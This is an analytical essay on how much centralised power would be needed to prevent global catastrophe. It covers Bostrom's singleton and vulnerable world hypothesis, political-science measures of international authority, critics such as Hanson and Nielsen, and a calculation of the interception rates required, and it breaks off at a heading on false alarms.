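# How Much Centralised Power Is Needed to Prevent Global Catastrophe, and How It Could Be Estimated

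## What is being asked, and how can centralised power be measured?

Centralised power is the ability of one body to make binding decisions for others and to enforce them. States have a lot of this power over the people in their territory, and international bodies have much less over states. People who study global catastrophes, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced AI, disagree about how much centralised power humanity needs. Some think survival depends on a world authority, because as long as nearly 200 governments decide for themselves, one of them or someone living under one will eventually cause irreparable harm. Others think that treaties, controls shared among many bodies and better defences are enough, and some of them consider a world authority the worst danger.

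The dispute took its modern form after Hiroshima. In *One World or None* (1946), Einstein, Oppenheimer and other scientists wrote about what the bomb meant for world politics. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that many of the bomb's makers favoured international control of atomic energy after the war, but their views carried little weight. No world authority followed, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. It is still unclear whether sceptics of such an authority were right or the world was lucky.

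Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument a more abstract vocabulary. Bostrom (1998) used the word "singleton" on a mailing list in November 1998, but admitted having no really good definition of it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005; published in a journal in 2006) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can defeat any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist, or a moral code that spread to everyone because following it benefited them. Any of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, but acknowledged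 that if it went bad, there would be no other states to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or inspire its reformers.

However, the singleton is a poor measure of the minimum power needed to prevent a catastrophe. Preventing one kind of catastrophe does not obviously require the power to defeat every rival, and the version of the singleton based on a moral code has no central authority.

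In September 2026 the same dispute arose over AI at the United Nations. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 governments, led by Finland and Norway, declared that humans must keep control of AI, and that a day later President Trump rejected every international scheme for governing it. By the end of October more than 30 political leaders had endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), PYMNTS's summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr. Many people take positions between these two. LaForge and Orr want middle powers such as India, Japan and Brazil to open their combined markets only to AI companies that meet common safety requirements. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, asks every country to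 license AI companies itself. Neither plan needs a world authority, but both need governments that are willing to keep companies out of their markets.

### The quantity in dispute

To give a definite answer to how much centralised power is enough, we must specify a catastrophe, a period and a tolerated risk, which is the probability of catastrophe over that period that counts as low enough. We must then assess one candidate regime at a time, meaning one specific set of powers and institutions. The minimum sufficient power is the smallest amount of centralised power that keeps the risk of that catastrophe below the tolerated level over that period.

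Let r(G) be the probability that the catastrophe happens within T years under regime G, and let ε be the tolerated risk. G is sufficient if r(G) ≤ ε. A sufficient regime is minimal if no regime with less power is sufficient. A sufficient regime may not exist, and there may be more than one minimal regime.

Bostrom offers a default threshold for catastrophe: an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He deliberately set it below human extinction because he was asking whether the consequences of doing nothing are bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and a disaster well short of extinction could be that bad.

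A regime can be sufficient over one period and insufficient over a longer one, even if its powers do not change. A tolerated risk of 1 per cent over a century allows roughly one chance in 10,000 each year. Over a thousand years, the same yearly chance comes to about 9.5 per cent.

Much of the argument confuses what is sufficient with what is necessary. Suppose that either a world inspectorate or export controls by the handful of states with the key suppliers would keep some risk below the tolerated level. Each regime is then sufficient, but neither is necessary, because a power is necessary only if every sufficient regime includes it. A single sufficient regime without a world authority would therefore refute the claim that a world authority is necessary, whereas proving that claim requires ruling out every alternative, including regimes that nobody has designed yet.

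The minimum also differs from the optimum, because power has drawbacks and dangers of its own. In an invented example, a modest regime leaves a 1 per cent risk of the catastrophe, which is just tolerable, and adds a 0.1 per cent risk of lasting tyranny. A stronger regime cuts the first risk to 0.2 per cent but raises the second to 0.3 per cent. Somebody who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should prefer the stronger regime, even though it exceeds the minimum, because the total risk is roughly 0.5 per cent rather than 1.1. If the stronger regime's risk of tyranny were 3 per cent, that person should prefer the modest one. If every sufficient regime carried that 3 per cent risk, the best choice might be a regime too weak to keep the risk of catastrophe within the tolerated level. An estimate of the minimum is therefore not enough to decide how much power to grant, though it is hard to discuss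 the question sensibly without one.

### Individuals, states and the world

No single estimate can cover every threat, because the surveillance needed depends on how hard a weapon is to make. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, so a government can do much to control these weapons by watching a small number of plants and stockpiles. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass could cause the same explosion. The authorities would then have to watch almost everyone.

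He separates two capacities that a threat may call for. Preventive policing is a state's ability to stop individuals or small groups before they carry out a destructive act. Global governance means arrangements that solve coordination problems between states, with or without a world government. Better policing is little help in an arms race where whoever strikes first wins, because the danger comes from governments themselves. A treaty that removes their incentive to strike first would address that danger, but it does nothing to stop a lone fanatic with a laboratory.

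Authorities differ in whom they command. A state commands individuals within its borders. An international body may command states and leave them to govern their own citizens. A fully worldwide authority would command individuals everywhere, even if their governments objected. Real arrangements mix these levels. For example, the 15-member UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member state to pass and enforce its own laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A worldwide rule does not by itself require a worldwide police force, although it may if some states cannot or will not enforce it.

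### Six dimensions of centralised power

"More" and "less" power can mean at least six different things.

Scope is the range of subjects on which a body may decide. In *Delegation and pooling*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) count one policy handled by the Universal Postal Union and about 20 handled by the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS).

Intrusiveness is how far the body may look into, or interfere with, what others do. An organisation that only collects governments' reports on themselves is at the low end. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) may check compliance on site, which leaves a government less room to choose what outsiders learn. Bostrom thinks a general defence against easy mass destruction would need real-time worldwide surveillance, which is far more intrusive than anything that exists.

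Reach is the set of people and states that the decisions bind. Resolution 1540 covers all UN members, while the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine covers a few states along a river. Reach can also extend to individuals within states. The ECOWAS court hears cases from private individuals, and its rulings have direct effect.

The power to override is the power to bind somebody who objects. NATO has almost none, since it decides by consensus. UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, and ICAO, its civil aviation organisation, have abolished the national veto in all six decision areas that political scientists track. The UN Security Council can override most countries, but it can't override any of its five permanent members on substantive matters.

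Speed is the time between a danger coming to light and a binding decision. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) used to need two-thirds of its members to ratify a new rule before it took effect, which became harder as membership grew. In 1972 it began to use tacit consent, under which it presumes a state has ratified a rule unless the state objects within a set time. Tacit consent could matter a good deal against a danger that develops in months, even though it gives the IMO no authority over new subjects and no new right of inspection.

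Reversibility is how easily those under an authority can take the power back. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, had the final say over its budget from 1952 until 1967. At the other extreme, Bostrom suggests that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might last forever. International organisations' powers do shrink, though less often than they grow. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017) followed 76 of these organisations from 1950 to 2010 in *From Scoring to Aggregation*. States' collective decision-making power increased in 37 of them, declined in 12 and stayed level in 27.

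### How political scientists score authority

These counts come from the Measure of International Authority (MIA), one of two datasets that measure the power of international bodies. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017) built it to study why states hand over authority, not with catastrophe in mind. They divide authority into two independent dimensions, delegation and pooling. States delegate authority when they give it to a body that does not answer to them, such as a secretariat, a court or an elected parliament. States pool authority when they decide jointly and each gives up some of its ability to block the result. The dataset scores both dimensions in six decision areas: policy making, constitutional reform, the budget, members that fail to pay, the admission of members and their suspension.

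For *Measuring International Authority* (2017), Hooghe, Marks and colleagues used organisations' written rules to code 34 items, which gives between 57 and 134 observations a year for each organisation. They have extended the scores to 2019 on their data page, *International authority* (2023), where they tell users to use version 4 because a coding error in version 2 affected some delegation scores.

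To score pooling, Hooghe and colleagues start with the voting rule, which scores 0 if each state decides for itself, 0.33 for unanimity or consensus, 0.66 for a supermajority and 1 for a simple majority. They multiply this by a weight for how binding the decision is (1, 0.75 or 0.25) and another for ratification, which runs from 1 if no state has to ratify down to 0.25 if all of them must. A body that makes conditionally binding rules by supermajority, and whose rules apply only to the states that ratify them, scores 0.66 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.25, for the final decision on policy. A body that decides by consensus, but whose decisions are fully binding without ratification, scores 0.33. Giving up the veto therefore adds little to the score if a state can decline to ratify. The team scores agenda setting in the same way, then averages over both stages and all six areas.

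The delegation score is the average of scores for agenda setting, final decisions and dispute settlement. Scoring starts with the membership of each body. An assembly gets 0 if member states choose all of its members and 1 if voters elect at least half of them. An executive gets 1 if most of its members take no voting instructions from a government. The dispute settlement score is the average of seven items, such as whether rulings are binding and whether anyone other than a state can bring a case.

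In 2010 pooling and delegation were only weakly correlated across organisations (0.14). The IMO was in the top 10 per cent for pooling, since its members decide nearly everything by simple majority, but its staff of about 300 had very little authority. ECOWAS was in the top 10 per cent for delegation, thanks to a strong secretariat, court and parliament, but in the bottom third for pooling, because its members kept their vetoes on everything except peacekeeping. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation scored almost zero on both. Independent final authority is very rare. The average delegation score for final decisions is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median is 0.

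The contrast between the IMO and ECOWAS fits a wider pattern. Hooghe and Marks compared 72 organisations and found that states delegate more to those with broader portfolios but pool less authority in them. They argue that states cannot foresee everything a broad organisation will have to deal with, so they hire independent staff to fill in the gaps. Breadth also makes it more likely that a decision will cause trouble at home, so states keep their veto. This is a problem for proposals for a general world authority, which would need both broad scope and the power to override member states. States have seldom combined the two, and the organisations that pool most tend to be global and have a single task. However, the comparison covers choices made in fairly ordinary times, and governments that had just lived through a catastrophe, or narrowly avoided one, might choose differently.

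The second dataset, *The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021), covers how organisations act on their members, whereas most of the MIA's decision areas concern an organisation's internal affairs. It codes 34 organisations, up to 2013, on seven functions: setting the agenda, making rules, monitoring, interpreting norms, enforcing, generating knowledge and evaluating the organisation's own work. Each function gets one score for autonomy, which is high when no single state controls the decision, and one for bindingness, which is high when the decision leaves states little discretion. The function's authority score is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). An organisation's overall score is the sum of its seven authority scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

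Because the two qualities are multiplied rather than averaged, a zero on either makes the whole score zero. NATO's decisions bind its members tightly, but every ally has to agree to them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific panel, has ample freedom to reach its own conclusions, but they bind nobody. Zürn and colleagues argue that a body needs some of each quality to have any authority over states.

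On this scale, the European Union scored 0.70 in 2010, the UN 0.62, the IMF 0.54 and the Arab Maghreb Union 0. The average was 0.27. The scores for separate functions matter more here, because a regime to prevent catastrophe would consist largely of monitoring and enforcement. Across all the organisations and years, monitoring averages 0.14 and enforcement 0.17, compared with 0.45 for agenda setting. States have been much slower to hand over monitoring and enforcement than the power to propose, make or interpret rules.

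### Why one scale is not enough

Thirty-three organisations appear in both datasets, and Zürn and colleagues ranked them on all three measures for 2010. Some of the ranks, with 1 for the most authority:

| Organisation | Authority (Zürn and colleagues) | Delegation (MIA) | Pooling (MIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| United Nations | 2 | 19 | 7 |
| IMF | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| World Health Organization | 10 | 22 | 2 |
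| UNESCO | 16 | 26 | 1 |
| NATO | 19 | 28 | 32 |

The World Health Organization ranks second among international bodies for pooling and 22nd for delegation, so how powerful it appears depends on which is measured. Measures of the UN's power also disagree, partly because the coders looked for different things. Under non-compliance, the MIA team coded whether an organisation can punish members that are behind with their payments, whereas Zürn and colleagues coded whether it can punish members that break its substantive rules, which the UN can do through sanctions. Sanctions are clearly the more relevant power for preventing catastrophe, but someone has to make that judgement before the ranking can be interpreted.

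Neither dataset directly scores speed or reversibility, though both cover the power to override fairly well and their monitoring scores take in some intrusiveness. Both rest on formal rules, which are public and damaging for a state to break, but which don't show whether a body has the means to use its powers. An inspectorate with the right to enter any plant in the world gets the same score whether it employs 12 inspectors or 1,200. *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations* (2021) partly fills this gap with data on the staff and budgets of six organisations, on the grounds that a body's power can grow gradually without any change in its formal rules.

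Deciding how to weight scope against intrusiveness is a deeper problem that better data would not solve, because no fact about the bodies being compared can settle which weights are right. Suppose an inspectorate may enter any plant in one industry, in any country and at any hour, while a council may issue mild instructions on any subject. The inspectorate scores 0.1 for scope and 0.9 for intrusiveness, and the council scores 0.9 and 0.1. Both average 0.5 if the two dimensions count equally. Counting scope double puts the council ahead by 0.63 to 0.37, and counting intrusiveness double instead reverses the result.

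One regime clearly has less power than another only if it has less on at least one of the six dimensions and no more on any of the others. Neither the inspectorate nor the council clearly has less power than the other by this test, and the same is true of most pairs of serious proposals. Which of the two is sufficient depends on the threat. If the catastrophe can start only in the industry the inspectorate covers, the inspectorate may be enough and the council may be useless. If it can start almost anywhere, the inspectorate will miss threats that start outside that industry.

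A single threat may also have several minimal regimes. For example, deep inspection of a few suppliers might keep the risk below the tolerated level, and so might light licensing of every user combined with an emergency power to stop work within a day. Either regime would fail if weakened, but neither is smaller than the other. The answer to "how much centralised power?" is then a list of regimes, and people who agree on the list can still disagree about which powers they would least mind living under.

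## Why might prevention need far more central power than exists today?

Bostrom gives the fullest argument that prevention might need far more central power than exists today. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are technologies that do good, and grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than good policy, and nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

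Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from its present state, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. First, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose their actions. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

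The limits on policing and global governance are hard to dispute, since murders and wars still happen. The size of the apocalyptic residual is more of a guess. Bostrom points to the variety of human character, and to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million (about 8,000 people today) would destroy civilisation if they could, whatever the punishment.

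### Four kinds of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause it. Bostrom's example, "easy nukes", is the bomb made from a battery, metal and glass. The attackers need not cooperate, because civilisation would collapse if hundreds of them each destroyed one city. The more harm a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, a single success would be enough to cause catastrophe. The remedy is preventive policing, and the world may also need global governance, because one country that refused to police its citizens would leave everybody exposed.

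In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong reasons to cause the destruction themselves. The Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, when each superpower could count on striking back after an attack, partly because missile submarines were hard to find. In his "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom imagines that submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived fairly well, and fear of being struck first could have been enough to start a war. The remedy is global governance, such as a ban on nuclear weapons with inspections intrusive enough to guarantee compliance. Stronger domestic surveillance could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

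In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little damage, and together they devastate civilisation. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases and the world heats by 15 or 20°C instead of 3. Preventing this would also require global governance, to make every state cut its emissions. It wouldn't require much preventive policing, because emissions take time to build up and states can punish polluters afterwards. If the harmful activity were very hard to observe, prevention would require both.

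In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk and causes the devastation by accident. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment sets off a process that turns ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Analysis suggests that the chance of this is negligible, but analysis can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute. Preventive policing and global governance are not direct remedies for this type of vulnerability, because nobody intends harm and Bostrom stipulates that the people in charge would go ahead even if they were well coordinated. More caution might help, provided that less cautious people did not then try the same thing.

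### Does he rule out the alternatives?

The case for such strong powers depends on how well Bostrom rules out weaker measures.

He rejects giving up technology because nearly all invention would have to stop everywhere, and he regards permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. This is a convincing argument against a general ban, but not against giving up one line of research, which he supports. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce. He also favours speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which he calls differential technological development. Both policies require some idea of which research is dangerous, and neither is a lasting solution if defence remains much harder than attack. A ban on one line of research must also hold in every capable country, which may require a good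 deal of global governance.

Bostrom argues that changing people's motives would do little against a weapon that almost anyone could make. Nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. It might be one or thousands, depending on how many people each could kill. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely and suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the group of people willing to attack, would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Simple arithmetic gives the same figures, because halving a number lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere within a range of three orders of magnitude, halving the residual lowers the probability of devastation by 0.3 ÷ 3, or 10 percentage points. With a range of six orders, it lowers it by 5 points.

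The result depends heavily on that assumed range. If we knew that devastation would take several hundred attackers and that barely that many existed, halving their number could prevent it. Motives are also easier to influence when only a few actors could cause devastation. Nuclear powers that got on as well as Finland and Sweden would have little reason to fear a first strike, and laboratories could screen their staff while a new biological technique was still hard to use.

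Bostrom thinks secrecy fails because someone will leak the knowledge or discover it independently. If 300 people knew a secret and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. However, he acknowledges that the public record is a poor guide to how often secrecy works, because fully successful attempts may leave no trace. A secret that lasts only ten years can still give people time to prepare.

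Restricting materials can be very effective, but only if at least one essential ingredient is scarce. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought one way of making a crude bomb was so simple that he refused to describe it. A physicist who read Taylor's remarks then worked out a design. Terrorists still don't have nuclear weapons, because nobody knows an easy way to make the plutonium and governments control its distribution.

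Deterrence fails against people who don't mind being caught, and the apocalyptic residual consists of such people almost by definition. Threats of punishment still deter everyone else, which matters if devastation would take many attacks rather than one.

Bostrom shows that each of these measures would fail against some imaginable threat, but not that all of them together would fail against any single threat. Combined, they could work much better than any one of them alone. For example, secrecy might delay an attack until governments had secured the materials.

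Bostrom also leaves little room for defence. In an Effective Altruism Forum debate about *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, its author maintained that good vaccines or protective equipment could deal with a deadly engineered virus without mass surveillance. A reader replied that a Type-1 vulnerability devastates civilisation by default, so anyone who assumes one has already assumed that such defences fail. The reply is correct, but it makes the need for surveillance partly a matter of definition. Whether a real virus is a black ball depends on which defences exist when it appears and what they cost. The author suggested that a vaccine at $1 a dose might be enough against a virus that costs an attacker $5 per infection. Another reader pointed out that a vaccine also has to be delivered. A defence may have to work everywhere and all the time, because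 an attacker may need to succeed only once.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive preventive policing could look like. Everybody wears a device around the neck, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag", with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and may question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities, and AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

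He notes that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. When the paper came out in 2019, there were about 7.7 billion people, so the system would have cost about $1.08 trillion a year. At market exchange rates, world GDP was roughly $88 trillion, so the cost was about 1.2 per cent, more than he claimed. His claim did hold at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. World GDP was then over $130 trillion and the cost about 0.8 per cent. Market rates seem fairer for cameras and data storage, which cost much the same everywhere, and purchasing power parity for the wages of local officers. If the price is still $140, growth and inflation have since brought the share at market rates down to about 1 per cent.

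The price is hypothetical, not an estimate, and it matters more than the choice of GDP measure. If the entire $140 per person went on officers who cost $14,000 a year each, there would be one officer for every 100 people. If each officer worked 40 of the week's 168 hours, one would be on duty for every 420 people. AI would therefore have to do nearly all the watching. Bostrom expects the system to save money overall by nearly eliminating many forms of crime. He also mentions a smaller version, in which only people on a list of "heightened concern" wear tags. It would be much cheaper and less intrusive, but it would miss any attacker who wasn't on the list.

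### Must the powers exist before the danger is visible?

Bostrom argues that if governments wait until a black ball appears, it could be too late to prevent catastrophe. They need time to see why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up the institutions, and a single holdout can delay an agreement for decades. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A reliable surveillance system would also take many years to build. Bostrom imagines a top laboratory publishing a result and, a week later, a blogger explaining how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have only days or even hours to react.

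He suggests that states could build the surveillance system in advance and leave it largely unused. He accepts that this would make oppression more likely, and proposes that the system operate only with the permission of several independent bodies.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is less worried about timing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he expected concrete signs of problems with AI before it was too late, and he wanted a compelling reason to spend resources now rather than later, when people will understand the problem better. A destructive recipe that spreads online could give much less notice than he expected from AI. Waiting is safe only if the warning lasts longer than the preparations take. The timing argument is therefore strong for weapons that need little more than information, and weak for slow dangers such as global warming. Even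 against a sudden danger, only the slowest preparations have to be in place beforehand. If officials could halt sales of a chemical within a day, they would not need to do so years in advance.

### How likely is a vulnerable world?

Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open. He says only that nobody should be confident, on present evidence, that it is false.

Hanson (2018) answered an early version of the paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, hacking or any similar technology let ever smaller groups do ever more harm, as many people in technology were claiming. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cited Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg had plotted an index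 of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But on that index the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

This is fairly good evidence against a steady slide towards easy mass destruction, but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery that makes it easy. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, the American military's chief of staff when the Second World War ended. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but his expertise in older explosives misled him, and he was certain that the atomic bomb would never go off. A commenter on Hanson's post also pointed out that lethality per dollar is a poor guide to what small groups can do if they can steal a weapon.

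Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, sets out a rough opposite of the vulnerable world hypothesis, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. It says that any set of technologies is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as they are. He assumed something like this for most of his life but now takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously. He does not think anyone can test that hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that could ever exist, and how dangerous each one is depends on the others around it. Fire, for example, does less harm in a place with fire-resistant materials and firefighters.

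A long record of safety doesn't rule out catastrophe, because a world could be vulnerable for a long time without anyone suspecting it. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Nobody there would have seen a fire. Once its inhabitants understood enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the sands alight, and the fire would spread because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

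The probability of the hypothesis is therefore largely a matter of judgement, and Bostrom says the case for stronger powers is roughly proportional to that probability. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 10 per cent chance of being true and thinks that, if it is, the new powers would have a 50 per cent chance of preventing the devastation. On those estimates, the powers would reduce the risk by 5 percentage points, so they would be worth having only if they added less than 5 points of equally bad risk.

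### General protection and particular threats

Bostrom claims that humanity needs much stronger policing and global governance to have a *general* ability to survive black balls. A general ability has to cover even the worst threats, including those nobody has identified yet. Any single threat, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war or advanced AI, may require less. Bostrom's own proposals for biotechnology are far more modest: background checks on laboratory staff, better tracking of key materials, and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, so that fewer people own the machines that make it. He warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and might not last. Still, anyone who uses his argument to support a world authority over a particular technology must first show that measures like these would not be enough.

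The capacities he wants are narrow. Policing must be able to stop acts that almost everyone condemns. Global governance must be able to prevent wars between great powers, arms races in weapons of mass destruction and the worst problems of shared resources, but it need not make states cooperate on much else. A single superpower that could impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency would also meet the hypothesis's requirement for global governance. Powers created for these narrow aims could still be used for others, though, since a tag that can detect somebody building a bomb can also detect somebody organising a strike.

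Bostrom says little about the practical difficulties and almost nothing about the downsides, because he thinks people already know them well. He also doesn't judge whether the powers would be desirable overall. Hanson objects that scholars who look for new advantages of governance should look equally hard for new disadvantages. This is a fair criticism of how the debate has developed, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, who claims to offer only one consideration among several.

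Hanson's other objection is that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers advise against changing the law to suit extreme cases, and extreme but unlikely scenarios can favour less governance as well as more. He also thinks governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites their response to fears about nanotechnology. A defender of Bostrom can answer that ignoring extreme cases is also a policy, and one a society could regret. Even so, the objection makes it harder to justify drastic powers with a thought experiment alone. Hanson would rather improve governance in general, to give people more of its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks.

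Nielsen calls the Panopticon an extreme solution, worth considering mainly if a catastrophic technology is imminent. He suspects there are other solutions but does not yet know which is the most promising, so this part of his criticism is more a hope than a rebuttal. He is more specific about how to make surveillance less dangerous, proposing research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would come with very strong guarantees that it preserved existing liberties while detecting catastrophic risks. He sees a lot of room for improvement because past systems have had little outside oversight, seldom divided the work among bodies with different motives, and often faced no effective competition. But he also thinks surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which would make competition hard to arrange.

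### Would a world system emerge anyway?

Some writers expect much stronger global governance whether or not anyone sets out to prevent a catastrophe. Hanson thinks a world government is fairly likely eventually, and in *Beware Competent World Govt* he worries that it might rot, destroy civilisation or prevent humanity from settling the universe. Jebari and Adler are more hopeful in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025). They define a world system of governance as global institutions that greatly reduce war between states, settle disputes with an authority that states regard as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. It could be a world state or a close union of independent states. They argue that thinkers in all three main schools of international relations predict such a system.

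Realists believe states put their own survival first. Some realists think states now have good reason to accept a common authority, because nuclear weapons allow even small states to destroy large ones. Constructivists believe ideas such as honour and recognition shape how states behave. One of them, Alexander Wendt, argues that people and states will struggle for recognition until a world state guarantees it, and guesses that this will take about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to bind states together until war between them becomes virtually impossible.

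This support is weaker than it seems, because Jebari and Adler rely on particular members of each school, and John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, disagrees. He thinks that states will not peacefully submit to institutions that serve their rivals, and that oceans make it too hard for any country to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler reply that drones, satellites and cyber weapons have made distance less of an obstacle, but they leave the argument about institutions to others. They base their estimate that the change will take centuries rather than millennia partly on the growth of trade from about 25 per cent of world GDP in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022, but 50 years is a short period from which to extrapolate so far.

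The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that uniting the world would make humanity much safer. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a world government would have about 20 times as much incentive to protect humanity as the United States has. Thorstad thinks that difference is too small if the risk is high. Jebari and Adler answer that the main benefit would come from ending wars and arms races between great powers. This is a good reply, but they define a world system partly by its success in preventing war, so their argument doesn't show which institutions would prevent it.

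Jebari and Adler also treat very different institutions as equivalent. Wendt's world state would have a monopoly on organised violence. Daniel Deudney, a realist, proposes a federation in which several separate authorities must agree before anyone can use weapons of mass destruction, so that no single body controls them. If both would make humanity about equally safe, as Jebari and Adler suggest, Deudney's federation would do so with far less centralised power. Neither institution is designed mainly to stop small groups. Jebari and Adler consider terrorist attacks unlikely to cause extinction, but Bostrom counts less severe disasters as catastrophes and fears that a few people could cause one. An authority that took two centuries to form would also come too late to stop a weapon that anyone could learn to make next week.

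## How reliable would prevention have to be, and what lowers the requirement?

If almost anyone could cause mass destruction, stopping most attackers would not be enough. A short calculation shows how close to perfect prevention would have to be, and what would make the task easier. It uses the interception rate, which is the share of otherwise successful attempts at mass destruction that somebody stops in time:

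catastrophes a year = people with access × share willing × yearly chance that a willing person tries × chance of success × (1 − interception rate)

If attempts are independent and the rate stays constant, the probability of no catastrophe over T years is exp(−rate × T).

Suppose, for illustration, that all 8 billion people have access to a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and that one in a million is willing to use it, which is roughly Bostrom's guess. If 1 per cent of those 8,000 people try each year and 10 per cent of attempts would succeed without interception, there would be 80 attempts and 8 catastrophes a year. To keep the risk to 1 per cent over a century, the rate of catastrophes must fall to about 0.0001 a year. Only one in 80,000 otherwise successful attempts can get through, so about 99.999 per cent must be intercepted.

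If only 20,000 people have access, with the same mix of motives and skills, the risk over a century is about 0.2 per cent without any interception.

| People with access | Catastrophes a year without interception | Interception rate needed for a 1 per cent risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 | 99.999% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 99.99% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 99% |
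| 1 million | 0.001 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | none |

A tenfold cut in any of the other factors has the same effect as a tenfold cut in access. If access falls to 10 million people and better defences cut the chance of success from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, an interception rate of 90 per cent is enough.

The top row shows why an easy weapon seems to call for a world authority. Even if the authority stopped every attempt while its surveillance was running, a breakdown of seven minutes a year would use up the whole allowance for failure. So would leaving out one country with about as many people as Tonga (100,000). Both figures assume that attackers are spread evenly over time and territory. Attackers could instead move to the unwatched country or wait for a breakdown, so the tolerable gaps would be smaller still.

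### False alarms

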